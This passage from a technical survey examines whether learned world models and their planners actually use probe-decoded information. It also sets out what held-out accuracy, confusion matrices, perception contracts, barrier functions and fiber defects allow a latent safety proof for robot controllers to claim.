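For the last control, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an edit on how completely it changes the target and how little it changes everything else. It combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, so an edit that does nothing scores poorly even though it leaves everything else intact. In a rollout, the check that everything else stays the same applies only at the moment of the edit, because making a car faster should also change its position a second later.

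### Information that persists without affecting predictions

*Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) describes a signal that a probe could decode from a small DreamerV3 model but that the model's predictions did not measurably depend on. The signal, which Aadithiyan calls confusion, indicated whether the model's recent predictions had been poor. Aadithiyan erased it from 600 latents and compared this with erasing 50 random directions. Erasing the signal lowered the probe's score by 0.59, while erasing random directions barely changed it. Half of the effect remained ten steps later, so the dynamics carried the signal forward. But erasing the signal changed the error in imagined rollouts and in the next predicted observation no more than erasing random directions did. The prediction result was the same in all five trained models.

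Aadithiyan nevertheless describes the signal as causally used, because erasing it also changed when the agent checked a real observation instead of relying on its imagination. But the agent decides when to check by comparing the probe's score with a threshold. Editing the direction the probe reads was therefore almost certain to change that decision, and the change shows nothing about the world model's predictions.

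### Size of change in IRIS

Zhang shifted the latents in the fifth layer of IRIS along the directions of linear probes and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for the next image before and after the shift. In Breakout, the divergence had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the size of the shift for every quantity tested, including the positions of the ball and the paddle. For the largest shift, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations and probably relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's.

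The correlations are weak evidence that the dynamics use the decoded information. For small shifts along any direction that has an effect, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift. The correlation between evenly spaced numbers, starting at zero, and their squares is about 0.97. Random directions could therefore have produced correlations as high as those Zhang found, and the paper reports no comparison with them.

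The difference between the paddle and the ball is also hard to interpret. Zhang moved the latent by the same distance in each case, but that distance may correspond to a few pixels for the ball and many more for the paddle. Dividing each effect by the change in the corresponding probe's reading would make the comparison fairer. If the difference remained, it would be a problem for a safety check, since the player loses when the ball gets past the paddle.

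Neither result shows whether the predictions changed in the right way. A model that moved the ball left when the edit moved it right would produce the same divergence. A stronger test would shift the ball's decoded position by ten pixels, generate the next images, and check whether the ball appears at the new position, continues at the same speed and still bounces off the paddle. Zhang acknowledges that shifting along one direction is a coarse intervention.

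### Othello-GPT and the direction of the change

The best-known test of direction comes from *Emergent World Representations*. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. They never gave it the board or the rules, but a neural-network probe could read the contents of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

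Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. This changes which moves are legal, so they could compare the moves the model ranked highest with the legal moves on the edited board. They counted an error for each legal move the model left out and each illegal one it included. The average was 0.12 errors per board after the edit and 2.68 without it. For boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. A random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce the correct new set of moves, so this result is much stronger evidence than a large change in the output would be.

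Editing a single layer was not enough for full control. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour using information that the edit had not changed, so Li and colleagues edited five layers in turn. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that editing one layer was not enough because several layers both build and use the board representation. World models that predict from several recent latents, such as LeWM, pose a similar problem. If the tester edits only the newest latent, the model may recover the old speed from the others, and speed will then appear unused even though the model uses it.

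Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later simplified the edit in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that a linear probe could read the board if it labelled discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Adding one vector per layer then worked as well as the original method, with 0.10 errors per board. But late in the game, the model often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has a second, simpler way of finding moves when few squares are empty. Their edits still worked late in the game, so a successful edit shows that the model uses the information but doesn't rule out that it also uses something else.

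In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrained models on small new tasks based on the Othello board and checked which boards the models treated alike. The models tended to group boards with the same legal next moves, even when the boards differed. The original training had only required the models to predict legal moves. A robot's dynamics model might likewise respond only to the aspects of an obstacle that mattered in its training recordings, such as whether the obstacle blocks the usual route.

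### A full test in a world model

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* applies most of these steps to a recurrent model of two colliding objects. The researchers first confirmed that the model predicted the right future when given an observation with an edited velocity. They then edited the original latent once, along four directions learned from other examples, and ran the model for 12 steps without observations. They compared the resulting predictions with a simulation that had the same change in velocity.

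Two of three newly trained models passed in runs both with and without a collision. The third passed only in runs with a collision. Random edits of the same size passed in none of the three models, and edits to the wrong object or at the wrong time also failed to reproduce the result.

Rollouts with an edited position met the accuracy standard in all three models tested, but so did the control rollouts, which had either a random edit or no edit. The changes in position were presumably too small for that standard to detect. Without the controls, the researchers could have reported that the models used position, even though the test could not establish whether they did.

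The velocity result may not hold for ordinary world models. The model tested received numerical observations of each object, and its training data included pairs of trajectories that differed only in an edited velocity. Robot recordings rarely contain such pairs.

In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) tracked the edit through the same kind of model. After one step, only 1–14% of its squared size remained in the original four directions. The dynamics had moved most of it into other directions, which varied between trajectories, but the edit still affected the predicted future. Checking the predicted physical outcome is therefore a better test than reusing the original probe, which could make it look as if the dynamics had discarded the edit.

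### Use by the planner

A robot can act unsafely even if its dynamics use the decoded information correctly, because the planner may score the predicted futures badly. Singh found such a fault in LeWM on the two-room task. A linear probe recovered the robot's position from the latent with an R² of 0.992. The dynamics were also good after 75 simulated steps, three times as far as the planner looked ahead, with an error in the imagined latent only 19% as large as the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

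Yet the planner reached only 26% of goals that were 100 steps away. Like the planner in the Push-T comparison by Wang and colleagues, it ranked actions by latent distance from the goal. Latent distance stopped rising once the robot was about 80 units from the goal and decreased slightly at distances over 120, so the planner could score a move away from the goal as progress. In 26 of the 37 failures, the robot finished further from the goal than it started.

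Singh then changed only the planner's score, leaving the encoder and the dynamics as they were.

| Score the planner minimised | Distant goals reached, of 50 | Extra cost of a wall between two equally distant points |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between latents | 26% | −4% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 0% |
| Learned estimate of the steps needed | 98% | 24% |

The second row shows that the information was already present and that the original score used it poorly. The third score did better still because it accounted for the wall between the rooms, even though it was less accurate about straight-line distance. With the weights released by LeWM's developers, decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70%, but the learned estimate reached only 34% because it was less reliable on imagined latents. These results come from one simple environment and measure how often the robot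 reached its goal, not how often it hit something.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found the opposite mismatch in controllers trained with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which earned high rewards even though their models' rollouts soon diverged from what actually happened. They suggest that the networks that choose actions may compensate for poor dynamics with predictive information of their own. Neither good nor bad behaviour is therefore evidence of whether the dynamics use a quantity.

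Changing the planner's score doesn't always help. Kwon and colleagues altered their driving planner to prefer latents without obstacles. The new score separated encoded latents with obstacles from those without, but the car still didn't avoid any obstacles. A likely cause is that information about the obstacles was lost during the rollout. But the experiment also removed the planner's ready-made steering manoeuvres and several other aids, so it can't show which change was responsible.

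Replacing one part at a time shows more clearly why a planner chooses unsafe plans. The researcher first runs the planner with the simulator in place of the learned dynamics. If it still chooses unsafe plans, its score or its search is at fault. The researcher then restores the learned dynamics but scores each plan by its outcome in the simulator. If the planner now chooses safe plans, the search can find them, and the fault lies in the predictions or in the original scoring of those predictions.

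### When a safety argument needs each kind of use

| Safety mechanism | Must the dynamics use the hazard information? | Must the planner use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for present failures, read from the current latent | No | No |
| Filter that checks imagined rollouts and can block any action | Yes | No |
| Planner that avoids hazards by itself, with no filter | Yes | Yes |
| Trained policy that acts on the current latent, with no filter | Not while it is running | The policy must |

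An alarm for doomed states belongs in the second row if its value function was learned from imagined rollouts, even though its only input is the current latent. In the same row, a planner that ignores hazards is safe as long as the filter works and has a safe action to fall back on, though the filter will have to block more plans.

The third row includes designs with no explicit safety check, such as the planner in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026), which does not test its paths for collisions. It relies on the learned dynamics to predict that the robot will not move into an obstacle, and corrects errors by replanning as the robot moves. If the dynamics ignored the box in the delivery robot's path, this planner could choose a route through it. Replanning would help only if the robot could still stop in time or the collision did no harm.

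## What probe accuracy allows a safety proof to assume

A read-out can be wrong in a few states even when the model's dynamics use the decoded information correctly. A safety proof has to rule out those states or limit the harm the errors can cause, and a probe's test score alone does neither.

### The premises of a latent safety proof

As before, h(x) is the true safety margin of physical state x, and ĥ(z) is the margin that a read-out reports for latent z. Let E(x) be the latent that the encoder computes for x. A proof in the latent space needs three premises:

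1. In the latent model, the controller keeps ĥ(z) at zero or above from every permitted starting latent.
2. At every reachable state, the model's predicted next latent lies within a known distance γ of the one the encoder will compute, and the controller still keeps ĥ(z) at zero or above when errors of that size occur.
3. At every reachable state, ĥ(E(x)) ≤ h(x), so the read-out never overstates safety.

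If the premises about the model and its error hold, the reported margin stays at zero or above on the real robot. If the premise about the read-out also holds, the true margin stays at zero or above as well. A read-out that satisfies this last premise is a latent certificate.

Held-out accuracy measures only the read-out, and it averages over a sample, whereas the proof's premise must hold for every reachable state. A probe that is 99.9% accurate on 10,000 test states misjudges ten of them, and if any of the ten is a missed hazard, the premise is false. Even a test with no missed hazards only limits how common they are likely to be.

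### What one pair of states can refute

If a safe state and an unsafe state have exactly the same latent, no read-out of the latent can classify both correctly, as with the two cars 20 m from the wall. If the robot can reach both states, one such pair is enough to rule out an exact read-out, however many other states a probe gets right.

The pair does not rule out a latent certificate, because a certificate can reject every state on the fiber. In the car example, the latent holds only the distance d from the wall, and the margin is the value function, d − v²/10. If cars can travel at up to 20 m/s, the lowest value on the fiber is d − 40. A certificate can use this value for every car, as if all were at top speed, and accept only those at least 40 m from the wall. If a limiter holds all cars to 10 m/s, the same latent supports a certificate of d − 10. The certificate a latent can support therefore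 depends on which states are reachable as well as on the encoder.

### Confusion matrices and model checking

Some proofs allow for an imperfect read-out by using the measured rate of each kind of error to calculate how often those errors lead to failure. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. They divided headings into three classes and counted TaxiNet's answers on 11,108 labelled images. The table shows the resulting confusion matrix as percentages.

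| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A second matrix covers position. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with these percentages and combined them with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to form a Markov chain, a model in which the next step's probabilities depend only on the current state. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the chance of failure.

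We can calculate the chance of failure within the first two steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. With the published rates, the controller wrongly turns it right 27% of the time, mostly because TaxiNet reads the heading as left. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right. From there, the controller turns it right again 3.7% of the time, which takes the heading past the 35° limit. The chance of failure within two steps is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%.

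This calculation assumes each misreading is independent of the previous one. If the same misreading persisted into the next image, for example because of glare, the controller would repeat the right turn every time and the chance of failure would be 27%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the distribution of images never changes and that the test images represent it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes this by using separate error probabilities for each environmental condition.

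The percentages are estimates. TaxiNet never classified "left" as "right" in 2,101 images, but even if those images were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals for the chance of failure, but the computation finished within two hours only for runs of up to four steps. With single estimates, the computation for a 30-step run took less than 0.1 seconds.

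They also tested a guard that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. It applies rules to the activations of TaxiNet's neurons, so it works much like a probe for the network's errors. About 82% of images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% without the guard. The computed chance of failure also fell. DeepDECS, an earlier method by Calinescu and colleagues, uses probabilistic model checking to construct a controller that meets its requirements despite the network's errors. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends this method to build a new controller when the estimated uncertainty changes.

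*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) puts an interval around every error rate before model checking. For the misreading that TaxiNet never made, its formula would give an interval from zero to about 0.23% at 95% confidence. The model checker then uses the worst rates within the intervals. The result is a lower bound on the chance of a safe run, with a stated confidence in the data.

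For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect more data and calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. They recommend reporting the median of these probabilities, because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But the median can be high even if nearly half the states fit badly, and those could be the states near the hazard. Their theorem supports the more cautious choice of reporting the lowest probability over all states.

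The same procedure would work for a probe, with the encoder and probe in place of TaxiNet. A conformal threshold supports a narrower claim. It limits the average miss rate for hazards that are exchangeable with the calibration hazards, but it does not measure how often misses lead to failure.

### Covering the state space

Finitely many tests can establish that a read-out never overstates safety in a region only if there is also a limit on how quickly its error can change. Let the error be e(x) = h(x) − ĥ(E(x)), which must be zero or more at every state in the region. Suppose e changes by at most K per unit of distance between states (a Lipschitz bound), and every state in the region lies within r of a tested one. If e is at least Kr at each tested state, it is at least zero throughout the region.

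The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the space is divided into cells 0.1 wide, testing the centre of every cell takes 10^n tests for n variables.

| State variables | Tests | Farthest point from a test | Time at 1,000 tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.16 | 116 days |

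Halving the cell width multiplies the number of tests by 16 in four dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. The bound K matters just as much. With K = 2 in four dimensions, the read-out must understate the margin by at least 0.2 at every tested state. With K = 20, this minimum rises to 2, which may leave no state the read-out can accept.

K also has to be a proven bound. The steepest change seen between samples is not enough, because a neural network can be steeper elsewhere. For a camera-based encoder, lighting, textures and everything else that affects the image count as state variables too. A covering argument is therefore practical for a small simulated system with a simple encoder, but hardly practical for a robot that works from images in an ordinary kitchen.

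### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies how accurate a controller's readings must be for its safety proof to hold. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² and starts braking when its estimated distance from a wall falls to v²/10 + 2 metres. Ignoring delays, it will stop in time if the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 2 metres, so that limit is the contract. If the contract holds, the proof that the car stops in time is exact, and engineers can test the contract separately.

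*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) requires a perception contract to contain every output the perception system can produce, over at least part of the range of environments, and calls this conformance. It reports that earlier work used data to build such contracts for lane keeping and automated landing, and used the contracts to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) contains case studies on landing.

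When a contract is built from data, the uncertainty lies in whether the network conforms to it. If the network exceeds the permitted error on one untested image, the proof no longer covers that moment. Peper and colleagues add that nobody had studied how well these contracts hold when the distribution of images changes. Contracts are still useful for probing because they set a specific accuracy requirement instead of a general one. In the braking example, an estimate that is 3 m too high can cause a crash, while one that is 10 m too low only causes an early stop.

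### Allowing for errors in the latent model

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out how much margin a proof loses to errors in the latent dynamics. Let γ be the largest distance, over all states in the region, between the predicted next latent and the real one. Let L limit how much the reported margin ĥ can change per unit of latent distance. The controller must satisfy

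ĥ(predicted next latent) ≥ (1 − α) ĥ(z),

where α is between 0 and 1. In the model, the reported margin can therefore shrink by at most a fraction α per step, and it never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. A function with this property is called a barrier function.

The real next latent may be γ away from the prediction, which can lower the reported margin by a further Lγ. So in reality

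ĥ(real next latent) ≥ (1 − α) ĥ(z) − Lγ.

If ĥ(z) is at least −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is at least −(1 − α)Lγ/α − Lγ, which equals −Lγ/α. A reported margin that starts at or above −Lγ/α therefore never falls below it. To keep the margin at zero or above, the designer has to add a buffer of Lγ/α.

Lutkus and colleagues give a complete proof for one example. A vehicle pushed by an unknown disturbance of up to 1 unit per second has to stay at least 4.5 units from another vehicle that moves at constant velocity. L is 1 and α is 2 (the continuous-time version of the condition allows rates above 1), so the buffer is 0.5 and the controller keeps a distance of 5. They chose the encoder by hand. It preserves the vehicles' relative position, which determines whether they are too close, so no fiber contains both safe and unsafe states.

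In their other example, a learned encoder for a cart and pole, they estimated the constants on a grid of states, which they acknowledge does not rigorously verify the system. The average prediction error that developers usually report would be even weaker evidence.

The formula also shows why two latents that almost coincide cause nearly as much trouble as two that are equal. Suppose a safe and an unsafe scene have latents a distance d apart, and the read-out must assign them margins that differ by m. Then L must be at least m/d, so the buffer must be at least mγ/(dα). With α at most 1, the buffer is at least m whenever the model error γ is larger than d, and it uses up the whole difference that the read-out was meant to detect.

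### The fiber defect

The theorem by Lutkus and colleagues requires the controller to stay among latents to which no unsafe state maps. It doesn't measure how badly a latent can fail this requirement. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues add that measurement. On each fiber they pick a reference state, and they define the fiber defect as

D(z) = h(reference state) − lowest h on the reachable part of the fiber.

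Suppose the reported margin never exceeds the true margin at the reference state, and D̄ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. Then

h(x) ≥ ĥ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄).

The first inequality allows for the worst state on the fiber, and the second adds the buffer for model error. The resulting bound is negative, so it limits how unsafe the system can become but does not prove it safe. To prove safety, the designer has to raise the required reported margin by both amounts and check that the controller can still maintain that margin at the new boundary.

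The two-coordinate system introduced earlier shows why accurate dynamics cannot replace a limit on D̄. Its encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂. With no control input, the coordinates follow

rate of change of x₁ = 0, rate of change of x₂ = bx₁ − ax₂,

and the true margin is 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂. Let x₁ = 0, ℓ = 0.5 and a = −1, so x₂ grows exponentially. If x₂ starts at zero, it stays there and the margin is 1 forever. If it starts at 0.01, the margin reaches zero after about 5.3 seconds and keeps falling. The latent is 0 in both cases at every moment, and the model predicts it without error.

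No monitor that uses only latents and actions can distinguish the two runs, even with the whole history. No certificate exists either, because the margins on the fiber have no lower bound. A certificate would be possible if the effect of x₂ on safety levelled off. For instance, a margin of 1 − x₁ − ℓ tanh(x₂) could never fall below 1 − x₁ − ℓ, so that value could serve as the certified bound.

### When lost information is tolerable

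If a is positive, x₂ settles by itself and the fiber defect stays finite. Mootz and colleagues varied a with b = 1, ℓ = 0.5, x₁ = 0.5 and starting values of x₂ between −0.5 and 0.8. The margin read from the latent state is 0.5 throughout.

| a | Upper limit on x₂ | Fiber defect | Lowest guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | None | Infinite | None |

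A slowly fading hidden quantity can thus still be dangerous, but its cost is a known number that the designer can allow for.

Control theorists call a system detectable if every part of its state that the outputs don't reveal decays on its own. Mootz and colleagues show that a safety certificate requires a weaker condition. In a linear system, under some technical conditions, a certificate exists if the margin does not depend on any hidden direction that grows. If it does, no continuous certificate exists. Toso and colleagues needed every non-decaying direction to be detectable because their controller had to stabilise the whole system. An engineer can check the safety condition before training a controller, because it depends only on the system's equations, the encoder and the margin.

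Information missing from the current latent may also appear in later ones. If x₂ influenced x₁, a monitor could work out x₂ from how the latent changes over time. But if that influence were weak, the calculation would greatly amplify any noise.

Hidden quantities that neither grow nor fade need separate treatment. Mootz and colleagues give the example of an encoder that keeps a pole's angle and angular velocity but drops the position and velocity of the cart beneath it. Dropping them did not make the latent model any less accurate. In two simulated runs, the pole began in the same state, but one cart started at rest in the middle of the track and the other started 1.5 m along it, moving at 0.5 m/s. The latents were identical throughout, yet the first cart passed one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second passed the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

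The hidden block in the earlier maze experiment also doesn't move, but it must be inside the maze. A certificate could account for its unknown position by treating every place the block might be as occupied, though the ball might then be unable to reach its goals.

### Estimating the defect for learned encoders

Mootz and colleagues then tried to estimate these quantities for learned encoders that compress the cart and pole's four state variables into two. The cart must stay within 2 m of the track's centre, so the margin is 1 − |p|/2, where p is its position in metres. They trained 30 encoders to predict their own next latent and imitate an expert controller. Another 30 were also trained so that a linear read-out could recover p.

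| | Without read-out training | With read-out training |
|---|---|---|
| Error in decoded position (root mean square) | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Latent-model error (mean) | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Estimated fiber defect (median) | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

An average error of 0.139 m on a 4 m track corresponds to only 0.07 in the margin, but the estimated defect was more than eleven times larger. In the worst pairs of recorded states, one cart was near the centre of the track and the other about 1.5 m away, yet their latents were almost identical. An average error cannot reveal such pairs. The latent-model error did not help either, since it was slightly higher for the encoders with the better read-outs.

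A bound is usable if the largest margin the read-out can output exceeds the sum of the model-error and fiber-defect terms. Without read-out training, these terms were typically about 0.20 and 0.80, which add up to the largest possible margin, 1. With it, they were about 0.35 and 0.03. The number of encoders with a usable bound also depends on the rate α, which the designer chooses. At the table's rate of 4, the bound was usable for 29 of the encoders with read-out training, but at a rate of 1 it was usable for only three. None of the others had a usable bound at any rate tested.

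These bounds still certify nothing, as Mootz and colleagues make clear. They estimated the model error and the read-out correction from visited states, and both could be larger at an unvisited state. They estimated the defect in two ways and kept the larger result. One compares recorded states with nearly equal latents, which usually lie on neighboring fibers rather than the same one. The other searches along a fiber but can miss separate parts of it or include states the cart never reaches. Their encoders also received the true physical state, which a camera-based world model does not have.

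A robot may still behave safely when the bound is missing. The controllers built on 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track. The controller built on the remaining encoder, which had no read-out training, let the cart reach the end of the track while the read-out still gave a margin of 0.26.

### A pipeline from images to a guarantee

*Pixels to Proofs* describes a planner that works from camera images and comes with a probabilistic guarantee. Its world model is a JEPA whose latent includes recent changes in the encoding, so it can represent speed. The planner works as follows:

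1. Conformal calibration sets an ellipsoid that should contain the model's next prediction error.
2. The planner accumulates these possible errors along a plan, which gives a tube around the predicted latents.
3. It chooses a plan and feedback rule that keep the whole tube where a safety classifier reports "safe", and within the part of the latent space that the data cover.

By the theorem, the latents encoded from the real images stay inside the tube for the length of the plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The method allows each of the plan's T steps an error probability of δ/T. Plans in the constrained experiments had five or ten steps, and each guarantee ends when its plan does.

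The theorem covers latents and actions, but not whether the physical state is safe. That depends on the classifier, which the researchers trained on encoded images of simulated scenes. The planner applies the classifier to predicted latents instead, and the tube accounts for part of this mismatch. If the tube holds, it also contains the latent that the encoder later computes, and the classifier labels everything in the tube "safe", though that label can still be wrong.

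The classifier has its own conformal threshold, which limits the share of violating scenes it accepts. This limit assumes that future violations resemble the calibration scenes, but the planner undermines that assumption. While the tube holds, the robot reaches only latents that the classifier accepts, so any violation that occurs is one the classifier missed, even if it missed only 1% of the calibration scenes. Calibration does not measure how often the planner's routes contain violations that the classifier misses.

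The guarantee for the tube also has weaknesses. It requires prediction errors under the planner to be exchangeable with the calibration errors. The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but according to the appendix they came from the expert runs used to train the models, which could understate the errors. For a task where two robot arms move a rope over an obstacle, the appendix sets the permitted error probability at 0.4, so the guaranteed probability is at most 60%. The tubes also rely on a linear approximation of the learned dynamics, and the theorem has no separate term for the error this introduces.

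The experimental results are much better than the guarantee. The table shows the share of runs without a violation, using about 35 start and goal combinations per task.

| Task | Planner with tubes | Same planner without tubes | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm avoids certain angles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gripper stays below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Rope clears an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% |

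Nakamura and colleagues designed the latent safety filter. Allowing for model error clearly helped in the last two tasks. But 35 runs without a violation show only that, for similar starts and goals, the violation rate is below about 8% at 95% confidence.

### Checking a set of states

So far, the read-out has been evaluated at a single latent, as if the encoder's input were exact. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) evaluate it over every physical state consistent with the measurement error. They represent those states as a zonotope, the set of points reached from a centre by moving up to a fixed distance either way along each of several directions. They then pass the zonotope through the encoder, enlarging it where necessary so that the result contains the latent of every state in the original set.

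With a linear probe, the lowest reading over the resulting shape has a simple formula:

lowest reading = w·c + b − Σ |w·gⱼ|,

where c is the centre and the gⱼ are the directions. If the reading at the centre is 0.05 and two directions can change it by 0.04 and 0.03, the lowest reading is −0.02. A check at the centre alone would report "safe".

Wu and colleagues simulated a drone carrying a load on a rod through a gate. Linear probes on an eight-dimensional latent state read out vertical clearance, sideways clearance and swing energy. The drone passed through the gate in all five test scenarios when the controller used the lowest reading, but in only one when it used the reading at the centre. Subtracting a fixed margin from every centre reading raised the number of successes from one to two. In 135 of 3,324 evaluations, the centre reading was safe but the lowest was not.

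The fixed margin did poorly because measurement error affects some read-outs more than others. On average, the error lowered the vertical clearance reading by 0.070 and the swing energy reading by 0.006, so a fixed margin of 0.031 was too small for clearance and larger than necessary for swing energy. The comparison covered just five scenarios, but it varied only how the controller evaluated the read-outs.

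The method does not complete a safety proof. The largest model error near the gate made all three margins in the transfer formula negative, and Wu and colleagues accept that they have not certified the physical system. The probes are also ordinary fits to data, so they may overstate clearance, and the calculation makes no allowance for this. The calculation does not cover fibers either, which are the sets of states that the encoder merges. As Mootz and colleagues point out, a better sensor does not shrink these sets, even though it shrinks the set of states consistent with a measurement.

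### The strongest statement each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Strongest sentence a proof may contain | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | "The read-out misjudges about this share of states." | New states come from the test distribution |
| A safe and an unsafe state with equal latents | "No read-out of this latent is right in every reachable state." | Both states are reachable |
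| Confusion matrix with intervals, plus model checking | "With this confidence, the chance of failure within N steps is at most β." | The error rates stay the same, and errors depend only on the current state |
| Conformal threshold | "The read-out misses a new hazard with probability at most ε." | The new hazard is exchangeable with the calibration hazards |
| Conformal tube | "With probability 1 − δ, the encoded latents stay in the tube for this plan." | Prediction errors are exchangeable with the calibration errors, and the tube calculation is valid |
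| Set-based evaluation | "The read-out reports 'safe' for every state in this set." | The true state is in the set |
| Perception contract | "The system stays safe while its readings obey the contract." | The models of the controller and the system are correct |
| Lipschitz bound and covering | "The read-out never overstates safety in this region." | The bound is proven, and the tests cover the region |
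| Proven limits on model error and fiber defect | "The true margin never falls below −(Lγ/α + D̄)." | The controller satisfies the barrier condition, and the reported margin never exceeds the true one at the reference states |
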